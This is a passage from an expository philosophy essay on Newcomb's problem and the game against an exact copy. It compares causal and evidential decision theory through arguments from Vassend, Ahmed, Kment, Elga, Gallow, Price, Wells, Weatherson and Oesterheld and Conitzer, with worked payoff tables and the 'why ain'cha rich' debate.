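and Claim 2 says that P(E | interfere) is lower than P(E) for every way of interfering. But P(E) is an average of these conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely the agent is to do each thing. If she has an 80% chance of leaving the system alone, then

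P(E) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82,

and leaving it alone *raises* the probability that it works, from 82% to 90%. In general, an average can't equal its highest term if any lower term carries weight.

Some philosophers deny that agents have probabilities for their own acts. Vassend replies that the argument requires only that the agent's beliefs be consistent with some assignment of such probabilities. A student who gives herself a 20% chance of passing if she studies, a 20% chance if she doesn't, and a 90% chance overall is plainly irrational, whether or not she has any opinion about what she will do. But there is no contradiction if the agent is certain that she will leave the computer alone, because the overall probability is then 90% and both claims can be true. Vassend's proof therefore works only if she gives interfering some chance, as someone who is still making up her mind presumably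 does.

In any case, evidential theory gives the right advice, since the computer is more likely to work given that she leaves it alone than given that she interferes. An evidential theorist can reject Claim 1 and say that leaving it alone is good news. If the computer has broken down about once every three weeks, it seems reasonable to be two-thirds confident that it will work next week. Vassend objects that an evidential theorist can't simply adopt that figure as her overall probability, because she has to allow for the chance that she will interfere. This is less strange than Vassend suggests. The computer's record comes from weeks when nobody was interfering with it, so two-thirds is more naturally read as the probability that it will work given that she leaves it alone.

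An evidential theorist could reproduce the causal reasoning by keeping two sets of probabilities, one for the undisturbed system and one that includes her own acts. Vassend's other, more important reply is that only causal considerations motivate this distinction. If she may choose her conditional probabilities on any causal grounds she likes, he says, she can imitate every causal verdict, and the two theories become almost identical. He is right that people need causal knowledge to work out what will probably happen if they pull a wire out of a computer. But an evidential theorist can use this knowledge as evidence and still judge her options by the probabilities that result. In Newcomb's problem, she can know the whole causal structure, including that her choice has no influence on the box, and the probability of a full box given that she takes only that box remains 99%. She therefore still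 takes one box, so the two theories remain distinct.

Vassend's argument thus supports the view that agents need causal beliefs more than the view that they should ignore evidence about what they can't influence. Someone who thinks the argument establishes all of causal decision theory has a reason to take both boxes, but she has the same reason to keep her token when she plays against a separate copy.

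## Can causal influence be defined without assuming the answer?

A causal theorist holds fixed whatever her choice doesn't influence, so she needs an account of what would have stayed the same if she had chosen differently. The banknotes and the copy's move seem to be easy cases. But in a deterministic world, the complete state at one time and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens afterwards. If she had chosen differently in such a world, something that seems beyond her influence would also have had to be different.

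### The past or the laws

Suppose a player in a deterministic world keeps her token. Yesterday's state of the world and the laws of nature together guarantee that she keeps it. If she had given it instead, either yesterday's state or the laws would have been different. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, takes an example from Cian Dorr about someone who did not blink a moment ago. Both "If I had blinked, the past would have been different" and "If I had blinked, the laws would have been different" sound wrong.

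On Lewis's account, if the player had given her token, the world would have been just as it was until shortly before her decision. Then a small "miracle", an event that breaks the actual laws, would have led her to give it. Dorr and others instead keep the actual laws and let the past differ, perhaps only microscopically, all the way back.

The choice between these accounts can matter a great deal in both games. Suppose a predictor scans the agent completely and calculates what she will do, and nothing the scan missed can affect her afterwards. If she had chosen differently without any law of nature being broken, the scan would have been different, and so would the forecast. A causal theorist who keeps the laws fixed therefore has a reason to take one box. On Lewis's account, the miracle can happen after the scan, so the forecast stays the same and the agent should take both boxes.

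Exact copies who see and hear the same things are in a similar position. If the laws hold, one can't give while the other keeps, but a miracle in one player's brain wouldn't change the other's move. So neither account supports treating the copy differently from this predictor, although a causal theorist's verdict on both depends on which account she adopts. If her only reason for adopting Lewis's is that it recommends two-boxing, she can't use it to defend two-boxing.

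### Betting on the Past

Arif Ahmed devised a test case that has no predictor. You have to take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause you to take Bet 2. In Kment's more exact wording, P is the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday and the actual laws together make it necessary that you take Bet 2. You are certain that the world is deterministic and that you can't influence the past or the laws.

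| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Take Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Let p be your probability for P. If you hold the past fixed, the bets are worth

Bet 1: $10 × p − $1 × (1 − p) = $11 × p − $1

Bet 2: $1 × p − $10 × (1 − p) = $11 × p − $10.

Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 whatever p is. But P is true exactly when you take Bet 2, so everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1 and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. Nobody could win or lose $10 without breaking a law of nature.

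Ahmed thinks you should take Bet 2, and Kment agrees, comparing Bet 1 to a bet that you are not taking that very bet. The case also challenges the argument from the friend who can see inside the box. A friend who knew that P was true would hope that you took Bet 1 and won $10, but the past and the laws together rule that out. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, leaving with $1,001,000 is rare but possible. A two-boxer can cite this difference to treat the cases differently, but she must then admit that an agent should sometimes not hold the past fixed, even when she is certain that she can't influence it.

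Holding the laws fixed instead gives the right answer here, because if you had taken Bet 1, the past would have been different and P would have been false. But Kment constructs another bet that causes trouble for this account. The new proposition is that yesterday's state *as it actually was*, together with whatever laws hold, makes it necessary that you take Bet 2. Someone who holds the laws fixed must also hold this proposition fixed, so Bet 1 dominates again and still always loses.

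Kment's example of two buttons suggests that a causal theorist can't avoid the difficulty by asking only what her act would cause, without asking what would have happened otherwise. The first person to press a button brings about an improvement in the world the next morning, and later presses do nothing. You know that Mary will press hers tonight. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement, but it will happen even if you don't, so you have no reason to press. To see this, you have to consider what would happen if you didn't press.

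Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson propose ignoring any outcome that the agent is certain her act could produce only by breaking a law. This removes the $10 win and the $10 loss, which leaves Bet 2 ahead. The proposal resembles deleting mismatched moves in the copy game, and Kment changes the bets so that it no longer helps. Suppose a coin with a 40% chance of heads was tossed yesterday. Bet 1 now pays $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads, and Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true *and* it landed tails. The agent could win or lose either bet without breaking a law, so the proposal removes no outcomes. With the past held fixed, Bet 1 is worth $0.60 × p + $0.40 and Bet 2 only $0.60 × p. But anyone who takes Bet 1 can be sure that P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, which has a 40% chance. Someone who takes Bet 2 has a 60% chance of winning.

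### Elga's dilemma

Adam Elga's "Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist" (2022) contains a more general proof, which Fusco reconstructs. An agent is very confident, but not certain, that a set of deterministic laws, D, is true. In each of two problems, she can raise her hand or leave it down.

In Problem 1, she wins a prize for raising her hand if D is true, or the same prize for leaving it down if D is false. Since she is confident of D, it seems she should raise her hand.

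In Problem 2, H is the proposition that the world's initial state would lead her, under D, to raise her hand. She gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does, and another $1,000 if she leaves her hand down. Because she can't influence the initial state, this is a Newcomb problem, and leaving her hand down corresponds to taking both boxes.

Elga proves that no causal theorist can consistently make both choices. Write Pr₁ for the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and Pr₂ for her probabilities on the supposition that she leaves it down. Elga assumes that neither supposition gives any probability to combinations that contradict themselves, such as D and H both being true while her hand stays down. Then:

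1. Pr₁(D) is at most Pr₁(H), because if she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true.
2. Pr₁(H) is at most Pr₂(H). Otherwise raising her hand would be better in Problem 2 for a large enough million and a small enough thousand.
3. Pr₂(H) is at most Pr₂(not-D), because if she leaves her hand down and H is true, D must be false.

It follows that Pr₁(D) is at most Pr₂(not-D). So she is no more likely to win Problem 1 by raising her hand than by leaving it down, and she has no reason to raise it. But if D is 90% probable on either supposition, H is at least 90% probable if she raises her hand and at most 10% probable if she doesn't. Raising it then adds at least $800,000 to her expected winnings from the million, while leaving it down adds $1,000.

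A causal theorist therefore has to give up the bet on well-supported laws, two-boxing in Problem 2, or the assumption that she evaluates both problems with the same suppositions.

The philosopher James Joyce's response to Ahmed would mean giving up the bet on the laws. If D is true, one of the agent's apparent options is impossible, so Joyce says that she isn't really facing a decision and should consider only what would happen if D were false. Kment objects with a bet on determinism itself. Betting for determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. On Joyce's reasoning, someone who is nearly certain of determinism should still bet against it, because doing so wins $1 if determinism is false.

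### Letting the probabilities change

Fusco denies that the agent must evaluate both problems with the same probabilities, because her probabilities can change while she deliberates. Suppose someone in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left her $10 in Hoboken if it forecast that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast that she would go. If she starts out 75% confident that it forecast Hoboken, staying has a causal value of $7.50 and going $3.75. But as she rides towards Secaucus, she becomes more confident that the money is there, and by the time she arrives, she is almost sure that going was better. Under Brian Skyrms's theory of deliberation (1990), she would stay because staying has the higher value at the start. Fusco allows either choice, since each looks best to someone about to make it.

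In the same way, the agent in Problem 1 can become nearly certain that she will raise her hand, and therefore that H is true if D is true. In Problem 2, she can become nearly certain that she will leave it down, and therefore that H is false if D is true. She starts both problems with the same probabilities but has different ones when she acts, so Elga's inequalities don't combine into a contradiction.

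This answer has support apart from Newcomb's problem. Causal theorists already needed an account of changing probabilities for Gibbard and Harper's case Death in Damascus. In that case, Death is waiting in whichever of two cities he predicted you would visit. The more confident you become that you will go to one city, the better the other looks.

But even as her probabilities change, the agent still has to choose whether to hold the past or the laws fixed. In Problem 1, she is now nearly certain that she will raise her hand. To conclude that leaving it down would be worse, she has to suppose that D would still be true if she left it down, and so that the initial state would have been different. If she held the initial state fixed, D would be false, and leaving her hand down would win. In Problem 2, she is nearly certain that she will leave her hand down, and she has to suppose instead that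 the initial state would be the same if she raised it, so D would be false. If she held D fixed, raising her hand would bring the million. Fusco says the approach isn't committed to either of Dorr's conditionals about blinking, but then it doesn't explain why the agent may hold the laws fixed in one problem and the past in the other.

Dmitri Gallow defended something close to this in a 2023 paper on counterfactuals. The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* summarises the view and raises eleven objections. According to Gallow, if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken. On his view, if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions would also have been the same. But the two claims don't together imply that the laws and the initial conditions would *both* have been as they are.

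The restriction comes from Gallow's rules for causal models. A correct model may include only variables whose values can occur in every combination. It can include your choice and the laws, or your choice and the initial conditions, but not all three, because the actual laws and initial conditions leave only one choice possible. Gallow has grounds for this rule independent of Newcomb's problem, because without it a model could represent playing poker as causing you to play cards. The restriction would let a causal theorist keep the laws fixed in Elga's first problem and the initial state fixed in the second.

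One of the post's objections uses three bets. The first pays $1 if no law is broken and costs $1 otherwise. The second has the same stakes but is on a proposition about the initial conditions. On Gallow's account, an agent who is confident of both propositions should accept both bets. The third bet pays $2 if both propositions are true, $1 if only one is and nothing if neither is. Gallow's account gives no verdict on this bet, because no correct model contains everything it depends on. It is hard to see how an agent could be rationally required to accept the first two bets when the account gives no verdict on a third that depends on the same two facts. Gallow replied to several of the other objections in the comments, for example by allowing that only reasonably natural variables can enter into causal relations.

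Gallow's account also doesn't seem to help with Betting on the Past. P is a claim about the past, so if P is true, it would still have been true had you taken Bet 1, and you would have won $10. The account therefore recommends Bet 1, which always loses.

### Keeping both fixed

Kment's rule holds unaffected facts fixed, including the past and the laws. If those facts rule out an option, no possible world exists in which the agent takes it and they all remain true. Kment therefore has her evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with them. On that assumption, if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, while if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1.

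This rule matches evidential decision theory when an agent is certain that facts beyond her influence settle her choice, and causal decision theory when she is certain that those facts leave her options open. If she is unsure, she takes a weighted average of the two.

In Newcomb's problem, the first agent, whose choice is settled by the past and the laws, takes one box, and the second, whose choice isn't, takes both. The verdict changes abruptly, because an agent should still take both boxes even if facts beyond her influence made one of the choices 99.99% likely, as long as they didn't settle which she made. Kment replies that this isn't surprising, because she evaluates each option on the assumption that it is possible. If the past and the laws settle her choice, only one option is possible, so from the assumption that one-boxing is possible she can infer that she will one-box and that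 the opaque box is probably full. If they leave both options open, she can infer nothing from that assumption about what she will choose or what the box contains.

Kment's rule recommends one-boxing to a convinced determinist, so he didn't design it to defend two-boxing. The argument for the rule is that imagining changes to facts a decision doesn't affect is a kind of wishful thinking. But the rule presupposes that, without backward causation, a decision doesn't affect facts purely about the past or the laws of nature, so it doesn't define causal influence.

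The rule would support the mixed pattern for someone who thought that the past and the laws settled her choice against the copy but left her choice about the boxes open. She should give her token and take both boxes, and she would be following one rule with independent support. However, she has the same brain in both games, so she would need a reason to think that determinism applied to it in only one of them. People often imagine an exact copy as a deterministic machine and a predictor as merely a good judge of character. That difference does not give her a reason, because the rule depends on what settles her own choice, not on who or what she is playing.

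If she is equally unsure about determinism in both games, the rule tends to favour the opposite pattern. Suppose that, whether or not determinism is true, she thinks each option equally likely and expects 99% reliability. Under Kment's formula, she should take one box if she gives determinism a probability above about 0.2%, but give her token only if that probability is above about 68%. At 10%, she should take one box and keep her token. As with the earlier thresholds, the difference comes entirely from the prizes.

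### Causation from the agent's point of view

Huw Price proposes defining causal influence so that causal and evidential decision theory don't conflict. He models this definition on an account of chance. Lewis held that someone who knows the chance of an event should normally have that same degree of confidence that it will happen. He made an exception for evidence such as a crystal ball that shows how a coin will land. Someone with that evidence should believe the ball and ignore the chance. Ned Hall proposed removing the exception by treating chance as whatever properly guides rational confidence. On this view, if a reliable crystal ball shows tails, the chance of heads isn't 50%.

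Price treats causation similarly. On his view, an outcome depends causally on an act if someone deciding whether to perform the act should assign the outcome a different probability given the act. The probability has to be judged from the agent's own position. Someone deciding what to do treats the act as free and doesn't predict it from its causes, as a spectator might. Causal beliefs would then be beliefs about the conditional probabilities that an evidential theorist should use, so causal and evidential decision theory would recommend the same acts.

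Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues for this with a bet on a fair coin. God offers you a free bet that pays $100 if you bet on heads and the coin lands heads, or $50 if you bet on tails and it lands tails. Going by the coin's chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails is worth $25. Satan then truthfully tells you that when you bet on this coin, it lands tails about 99% of the time. Betting on heads is now worth about $1, and betting on tails about $49.50.

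Lewis's view of crystal balls implies that you should use Satan's information and bet on tails. But suppose you may also decline to bet, so that Satan's information is now about what happens if you bet. Lewis's causal theory uses probabilities that are not conditional on your acts, so Price thinks it must use the 50% chance and recommend heads. Lewis could recommend the same bet in both versions only by ignoring the supernatural evidence and choosing heads, or by abandoning causal theory and choosing tails. Yet it would be odd to change the bet merely because you could turn down free money. Lewis set such cases aside as outside his theory's scope, which Price considers unsatisfactory when they include Newcomb problems.

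A causal theorist has a better answer than Price allows. Let b be your probability that you will bet. Your overall probability of heads is then

0.01 × b + 0.5 × (1 − b) = 0.5 − 0.49 × b.

Heads is the better bet only if this is above one third, which requires b to be below about 34%. You should expect to take a free bet, so causal theory also recommends tails, at least after you notice this. Price could object that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for her own acts. His argument would then depend on a disputed view about deliberation, the same view his definition of causation relies on.

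### News from the future

Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* offers a more general defence of causal theory in such cases. It describes a bet that costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. A reliable oracle, whose reports are caused by the future events themselves, has told you that the coin will land tails. If causal theory used the 50% chance, betting would be worth $25 and the theory would recommend a bet you know you will lose. But since your bet doesn't influence how the coin lands, you should hold the result itself fixed, not just its chance. You would then lose $50 by betting. People reason this way without oracles too. If you turn down a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, you say you would have won.

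This removes one supposed conflict between causal theory and supernatural evidence, but not the central disagreement with Price. In another of Gallow's cases, Santa has left you and your sister one present each, one containing a toy and the other coal. You must put a decorative sticker on one of them, and the oracle tells you that the present with the sticker will contain the toy. Evidential theory recommends putting the sticker on your own present. Gallow's causal theorist is indifferent, because the sticker changes your beliefs about where the toy is but doesn't move it. If your sister paid $90 to put the sticker on hers, someone who could see inside both presents would think she had wasted her money.

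On Price's definition, putting the sticker on your present seems to influence what is inside. Gallow knows of an argument for a similar conclusion, from an unpublished paper by Roberts, but assumes it is wrong. Anyone who already thinks of influence in the ordinary way will agree with Gallow. Price can reply that he proposes to revise the ordinary meaning, so the example shows how much his revision would change, but not that an agent should ignore the evidence.

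Price faces a different difficulty in the case of a pauper who is going into battle tomorrow. The pauper has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it, but armour would cost all his savings. The oracle tells him he will survive. If he is certain of this whether or not he buys armour, buying it doesn't change his probability of surviving. A simple version of Price's definition would then imply that armour has no influence on his survival. Yet if he buys it and survives, it very probably saved his life. Gallow thinks causal theory is right to count this in the armour's favour. Price says his view need not make causation relative to each agent's information, so he would presumably resist the simple version. But he would then need to set aside the oracle's report here while using Satan's report about the coin.

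The pauper is a problem for causal theory too, because its advice depends on how likely he thinks he is to buy the armour. Suppose survival without savings is worth 10 and keeping the savings adds 1. Causal theory then recommends armour if he thinks he is more than 20% likely to buy it, and going without if he thinks he is less likely. Gallow regards this dependence as a real problem, but an old one that also arises in Death in Damascus.

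### The predictor, the copy and the definition

Price recommends one-boxing when the predictor is supernatural, and he allows two ways of describing this. We can say that the choice causes the prediction, as Hall would say that a crystal ball changes the chance. Or we can keep the ordinary meaning of "cause" and say that rational choice doesn't follow causal belief in this strange case. In more realistic cases, such as a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, he sides with the causal theorists.

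Price's definition does not treat copies as a special case. If a player treats her choice as free and still finds it strong evidence about her copy's move, her choice influences that move by this definition, and she should give her token. The same reasoning applies to a predictor who simulates her. If treating the choice as free instead means ignoring any evidence it gives about its own causes, neither the template nor a predictor's brain scan gives her a reason to expect a match. A crystal ball might still be reliable, because it shows her choice however it comes about. On this stricter reading, she would take one box when the predictor is clairvoyant but keep her token when playing her copy, which is the opposite of the mixed pattern.

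Christopher Hitchcock's theory has a similar result. Gallow explains that Hitchcock's agent first supposes that she acts, then takes her evidence into account, including any news from the future. This makes her put the sticker on her own present, but otherwise it rarely changes what causal theory recommends. A copy provides no news from the future, so the theory treats it like the ordinary predictor.

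The ordinary notion of influence has support independent of the two-boxing verdict, since someone who had never heard of Newcomb's problem would accept the result of the experiment in which a coin sets one player's move. But a causal theorist also needs a rule for what stays fixed when the player herself chooses differently, and the experiment doesn't supply one. Lewis's miracles, Gallow's models and Kment's assumption of compatibility are all consistent with its result, but they imply different choices for a determinist. So someone who says "the box would have been the same whatever I chose" in a deterministic world has already adopted one of these rules, and she needs a reason for it other than that it favors taking both boxes.

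Price's definition can't provide that reason, because it starts from what a rational agent should treat as evidence. It doesn't help a defender of the mixed pattern either. She would have to show that her choice is better evidence about her copy than about the forecast before she could claim to influence only the copy. In a fair comparison, the copy and the predictor are equally reliable, so her choice is equally good evidence about both.

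## Does it settle the matter that one-boxers and cooperators end up richer?

One-boxers usually leave with far more money than two-boxers, and copies who give their tokens do better than copies who keep them. Since the players want money, one could judge their choices by winnings alone and set aside the argument about influence. That would favour one-boxing and giving, and so rule out the mixed pattern. Two-boxers accept that one-boxers end up richer but deny that this shows who chose well.

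### Begging the question

An argument begs the question if it relies on a premise that people who reject its conclusion have no independent reason to accept. The premise may still be true, but the argument gives opponents no reason to change their minds. One can test for this by finding the premise they reject and asking whether anything they already believe supports it.

An evidential theorist rejects the causal condition on dominance. Ordinary decisions give her no reason to accept it, because influence and evidence nearly always occur together in such decisions. The causal argument for taking both boxes assumes this condition, so it begs the question against her.

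A common argument for one-boxing also begs the question, as Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. The argument is that one-boxing has the higher expected return and that a choice is rational if and only if it maximises expected return. But "expected return" here uses the probability of a full box *given* the choice, so the second premise is evidential decision theory.

A two-boxer could look for independent support in realistic cases. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes realistic Newcomb problems in which the predictor is good but far from perfect, and Neal hopes everyone will find it clear that one should take both boxes. This would give an evidential theorist her own reason to accept the causal condition only if she agreed. Neal's other verdicts are closer to the reverse of the mixed pattern. He recommends one-boxing when the predictor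 is nearly perfect, because such a predictor would have to simulate people who couldn't tell that they were simulations, and he recommends refusing to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The argument from winnings can avoid the phrase "expected return":

1. On average, one-boxers leave with far more money than two-boxers.
2. The agent knows this when she chooses.
3. If an agent who wants only money knows that people who choose one option end up richer, on average, than people who choose another, she should choose the first.
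4. So she should take one box.

The argument is named after a taunt that Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, reports hearing from one-boxers: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Both sides accept the first two premises. The third has some appeal of its own, since people often judge investors and card players by their results.

Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, and they took all the money there was. They lacked the riches because these were "reserved for the irrational". He prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, to avoid suggesting that the choice causes the reward.

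He also asked whether one-boxers should accept this reply. They would have to if a good enough predictor could reward irrational choices whatever rationality turned out to be. To test this, he imagined a predictor who instead leaves the million only for people he expects to choose irrationally *by evidential standards*. If those standards favour two boxes, the predictor leaves the million for one-boxers, which makes one box the better choice by those standards. If they favour one box, he leaves it for two-boxers, which makes two boxes better. If the options tie, he never leaves the million, and two boxes are better by $1,000. Each assumption leads to a contradiction, so no such predictor is possible.

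A one-boxer can deny that anyone could know in advance that irrationality would pay so well, because knowing that a choice would probably go with a million would make that choice rational by her standards. Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff. His reply explains how a two-boxer can end up poor without having chosen badly, but only to someone who already accepts the causal view of what the two-boxer had to choose from.

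### Which winnings should one compare?

The third premise is too strong. In a variant Wells calls Bluecomb, a reliable observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and green-eyed people tend to take both. The one-boxers will be far richer, but each of them gives up $1,000, and someone with green eyes would gain nothing by taking one box.

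Evidential theorists agree that an agent who knows the colour of her own eyes should take both boxes in Bluecomb, because she learns nothing about the box from her choice. They can therefore restrict the third premise to people who choose with the same evidence. Wells instead restricts it to people who have the same opportunities. Suppose Newcomb's predictor looks for some feature of the brain that one-boxers tend to have. People with the feature usually find a full box and people without it usually find an empty one, so on Wells's view one-boxers owe their wealth to the feature, as the blue-eyed owe theirs to their eyes. Both restrictions rule out comparing people with different eye colours in Bluecomb, but only the evidential theorists' restriction preserves the argument for one-boxing.

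Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the disagreement as a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, after they appear on a game show. Each compares long runs of the same choice in her own way. The table below applies their comparisons to both games at 99% reliability. The first row gives average winnings in the circumstances a one-boxer or giver usually faces, and the second in those a two-boxer or keeper usually faces.

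| Circumstances | Take one box | Take both boxes | Give | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual for one-boxers and givers | $990,000 | $991,000 | $198 | $298 |
| Usual for two-boxers and keepers | $10,000 | $11,000 | $2 | $102 |

Erica and Chloe agree about every number in the table but compare them differently. Erica looks at each choice in its own usual circumstances, so she compares $990,000 with $11,000 in Newcomb's problem and would compare $198 with $102 in the game against a copy. Chloe compares the choices within a single row, where taking both boxes is always $1,000 better and keeping is always $100 better.

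Chloe eventually proposes that a choice deserves credit only for the wealth it creates, meaning how much more it brings than the alternative would have in the same circumstances. By this measure, one-boxing loses $1,000. She compares Erica to an heir who inherits a fortune and invests it badly.

Erica tests the proposal on a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20, while envelope X contains $100 if a 90% reliable predictor forecast that the player would take Y, and nothing otherwise. People who take X average $10 and people who take Y get $20. But on average, someone who takes X forgoes only $10, while someone who takes Y forgoes $70, because X then probably contains $100. Chloe therefore takes X and accepts that rational people will end up poorer. Erica finds this silly, and they don't agree. Their two measures of success repeat the original dispute, because Erica credits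 her choice with the million on the grounds that leaving the thousand is evidence the million is there, and Chloe refuses to give that credit because leaving the thousand doesn't put the million there.

### Nobody rewards irrationality in the mirror game

Lewis's reply seems to fit Newcomb's problem better than the mirror game. A two-boxer can complain that the predictor's policy favours one-boxers. But two copies who keep their tokens and get $100 each have nobody to complain about, because the organiser passes on whatever the players give up, regardless of how they reason.

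*On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post by a decision theorist who rejects that theory, lists a prisoner's dilemma with a clone among situations where, on the standard view, irrational people do better. The post adds that who does better depends partly on how one measures success.

Lewis's reply needs only the claim that the larger prize wasn't available to the person who missed it, so it doesn't depend on anyone favouring irrationality. A player whose copy keeps its token can make the same claim, because she would have left with nothing if she had given hers. The second row of the table describes both her position and the two-boxer's.

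A two-boxer can excuse her smaller winnings by saying that her reasoning was sound and an eccentric benefactor penalized it. A causal theorist who plays against her copy doesn't have this excuse, since the copy left her poorer by reasoning exactly as she did. If everyone played against a copy, they would all end up poorer by following causal theory than by following evidential theory, even though nobody rigged the game. This is a good reason to wish that people reasoned differently. But if a player can't influence her copy, it isn't a causal reason for her to give.

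The lack of a benefactor in the game against a copy doesn't justify the mixed pattern either. Newcomb's predictor doesn't reward a way of reasoning. It fills the box for anyone it expects to take one box, whatever that person's reasons. And if the predictor is reliable because it foresees how the agent will deliberate, her own reasoning explains the empty box as fully as it explains her copy's decision to keep the token. Someone who blames the predictor in one game and her own reasoning in the other is only citing different parts of the same kind of explanation.

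### Newcomb University

*Newcomb University*, a short play by Elga (2019), shows how easily people switch between the two comparisons. A potential donor, Ms Neutra, visits two laboratories. In the first, Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into what look like electrical outlets and getting painful shocks. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it.

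| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | A shock | A pleasant melody |
| Don't touch | A slightly worse shock | Nothing |

Touching the outlet is better in both columns of the table, so Causey touches it. But the scanners are so accurate that nobody has ever heard the melody. Everyone who touches an outlet gets a shock, and everyone who walks past is fine.

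In the second laboratory, Professor Evidentia is about to shock Neutra with a stun gun to spare her more pain. Last week a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would do this. It left Neutra alone if it predicted that she would, and gave Neutra twenty equally painful shocks if it predicted that she would refrain. Evidentia doesn't know which happened, but she expects Neutra to have had one shock in total if she fires and twenty if she doesn't. Neutra remembers last week and offers to tell her. Evidentia refuses to listen, because either answer would convince her that firing was pointless, so she would refrain, and the device would have predicted that.

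Neutra thinks both professors are irrational. They answer that the two situations differ only in inessential details. Causey's touching the outlets corresponds to taking both boxes. Holding fire does too, because one fewer shock is better whatever happened last week. So anyone who says Causey should leave the outlets alone should also say Evidentia should fire.

Elga agrees with the professors about this. He conjectures that the details mislead our intuitions in at least one of the scenes, but doesn't conclude that both theories are wrong. For example, we may suspect that the outlets are ordinary ones. He thinks a full defence of either theory has to explain why the opposite verdict is tempting.

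One explanation is that the two scenes make different comparisons easy. The corridor is full of people, some of whom touch the outlets and get shocks while others don't. The second scene has a single victim whose past is settled, so it is natural to ask what another shock would add. Neutra compares groups of people in the first scene and compares acts within a single situation in the second, and she condemns a professor each time. The mixed pattern of giving the token but taking both boxes may arise in the same way. It is easy to picture two pairs of copies side by side, one pair with $200 each and the other with $100 each, and just as easy to picture a single sealed box that either contains a million or doesn't. If that is why someone chooses this way, she is responding to how people usually tell the stories.

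### Cases where evidential theorists end up poorer

If average wealth measured rationality, any case in which followers of evidential theory ended up poorer would count against the theory. Wells constructs such a case. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a bill for $4,000. The agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying does not change what is inside. Before choosing, she sees whether a light is on, which depends partly on what is in the box and partly on a prediction of whether she will pay. If the light is on, the box certainly contains the cheque if she pays, but there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the bill if she takes it for free. Evidential theory therefore recommends paying, and it also does so when the light is off.

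An evidential theorist who looked at the light would therefore pay the $3,000 either way. She foresees this, so she pays a $2,000 fee not to look, then takes the box for free and ends up $1,000 poorer on average. A causal theorist looks, takes the box for free and ends up $1,000 richer on average. The coin gives them equal opportunities, so the causal theorist's advantage doesn't come from having been left more money.

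Arif Ahmed replied in 2020 that the comparison is still unfair, because the two agents know at the outset that they will follow different theories later and so have different evidence. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, answers that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different expectations about what is in the boxes, so if such a difference makes a comparison unfair, the original argument for one-boxing rests on an unfair comparison too.

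Weatherson adds a game of his own. A player sees how a fair coin landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin, but has almost certainly predicted what the player would announce for each result, then guesses how it landed. The player receives:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
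| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should announce Up after heads. After tails, an evidential theorist expects 44 from announcing Down, because the demon will have foreseen it and will guess tails. She expects only 34 from Up, because a demon who foresaw that she would always announce Up has to guess at random. So she announces Down, which lets the demon work out how the coin landed every time, and she averages 42. Under Gallow's version of causal theory, the player always announces Up, so the demon learns nothing from her announcement and she averages 127.

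An evidential theorist could reply that she does better after tails, the only point where the theories disagree, and does worse only after heads, when the demon's prediction has already ruled out the 400. That may be right, but it sounds very much like Lewis's excuse. Replacing the 400 in Weatherson's game with a number between 0 and 60 would leave evidential theorists richer than their rivals, without changing what either theory recommends. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists can't coherently use the argument from riches, but he doesn't treat the game as a refutation of their theory. He leaves open whether functional theorists can use the argument.

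### An offer that loses money

In Newcomb's problem the two-boxer at least leaves with more than she brought. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe an offer on which a causal decision theorist loses money she could have kept. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe the prediction is 75% likely to be right, and the buyer cannot use a coin or other random device to choose.

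| | Seller predicted B₁ | Seller predicted B₂ | Seller predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B₁ | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B₂ | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box she buys has a 25% chance of containing $3. On average she therefore loses

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25,

and an evidential theorist declines.

A causal theorist uses probabilities that don't depend on what she buys. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be her probabilities that the seller predicted B₁, B₂ and neither. B₁ contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and B₂ with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Buying that box is worth at least

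½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

She therefore buys. As soon as she has paid, her own choice becomes evidence that she can't ignore, and she values the box at only 75 cents.

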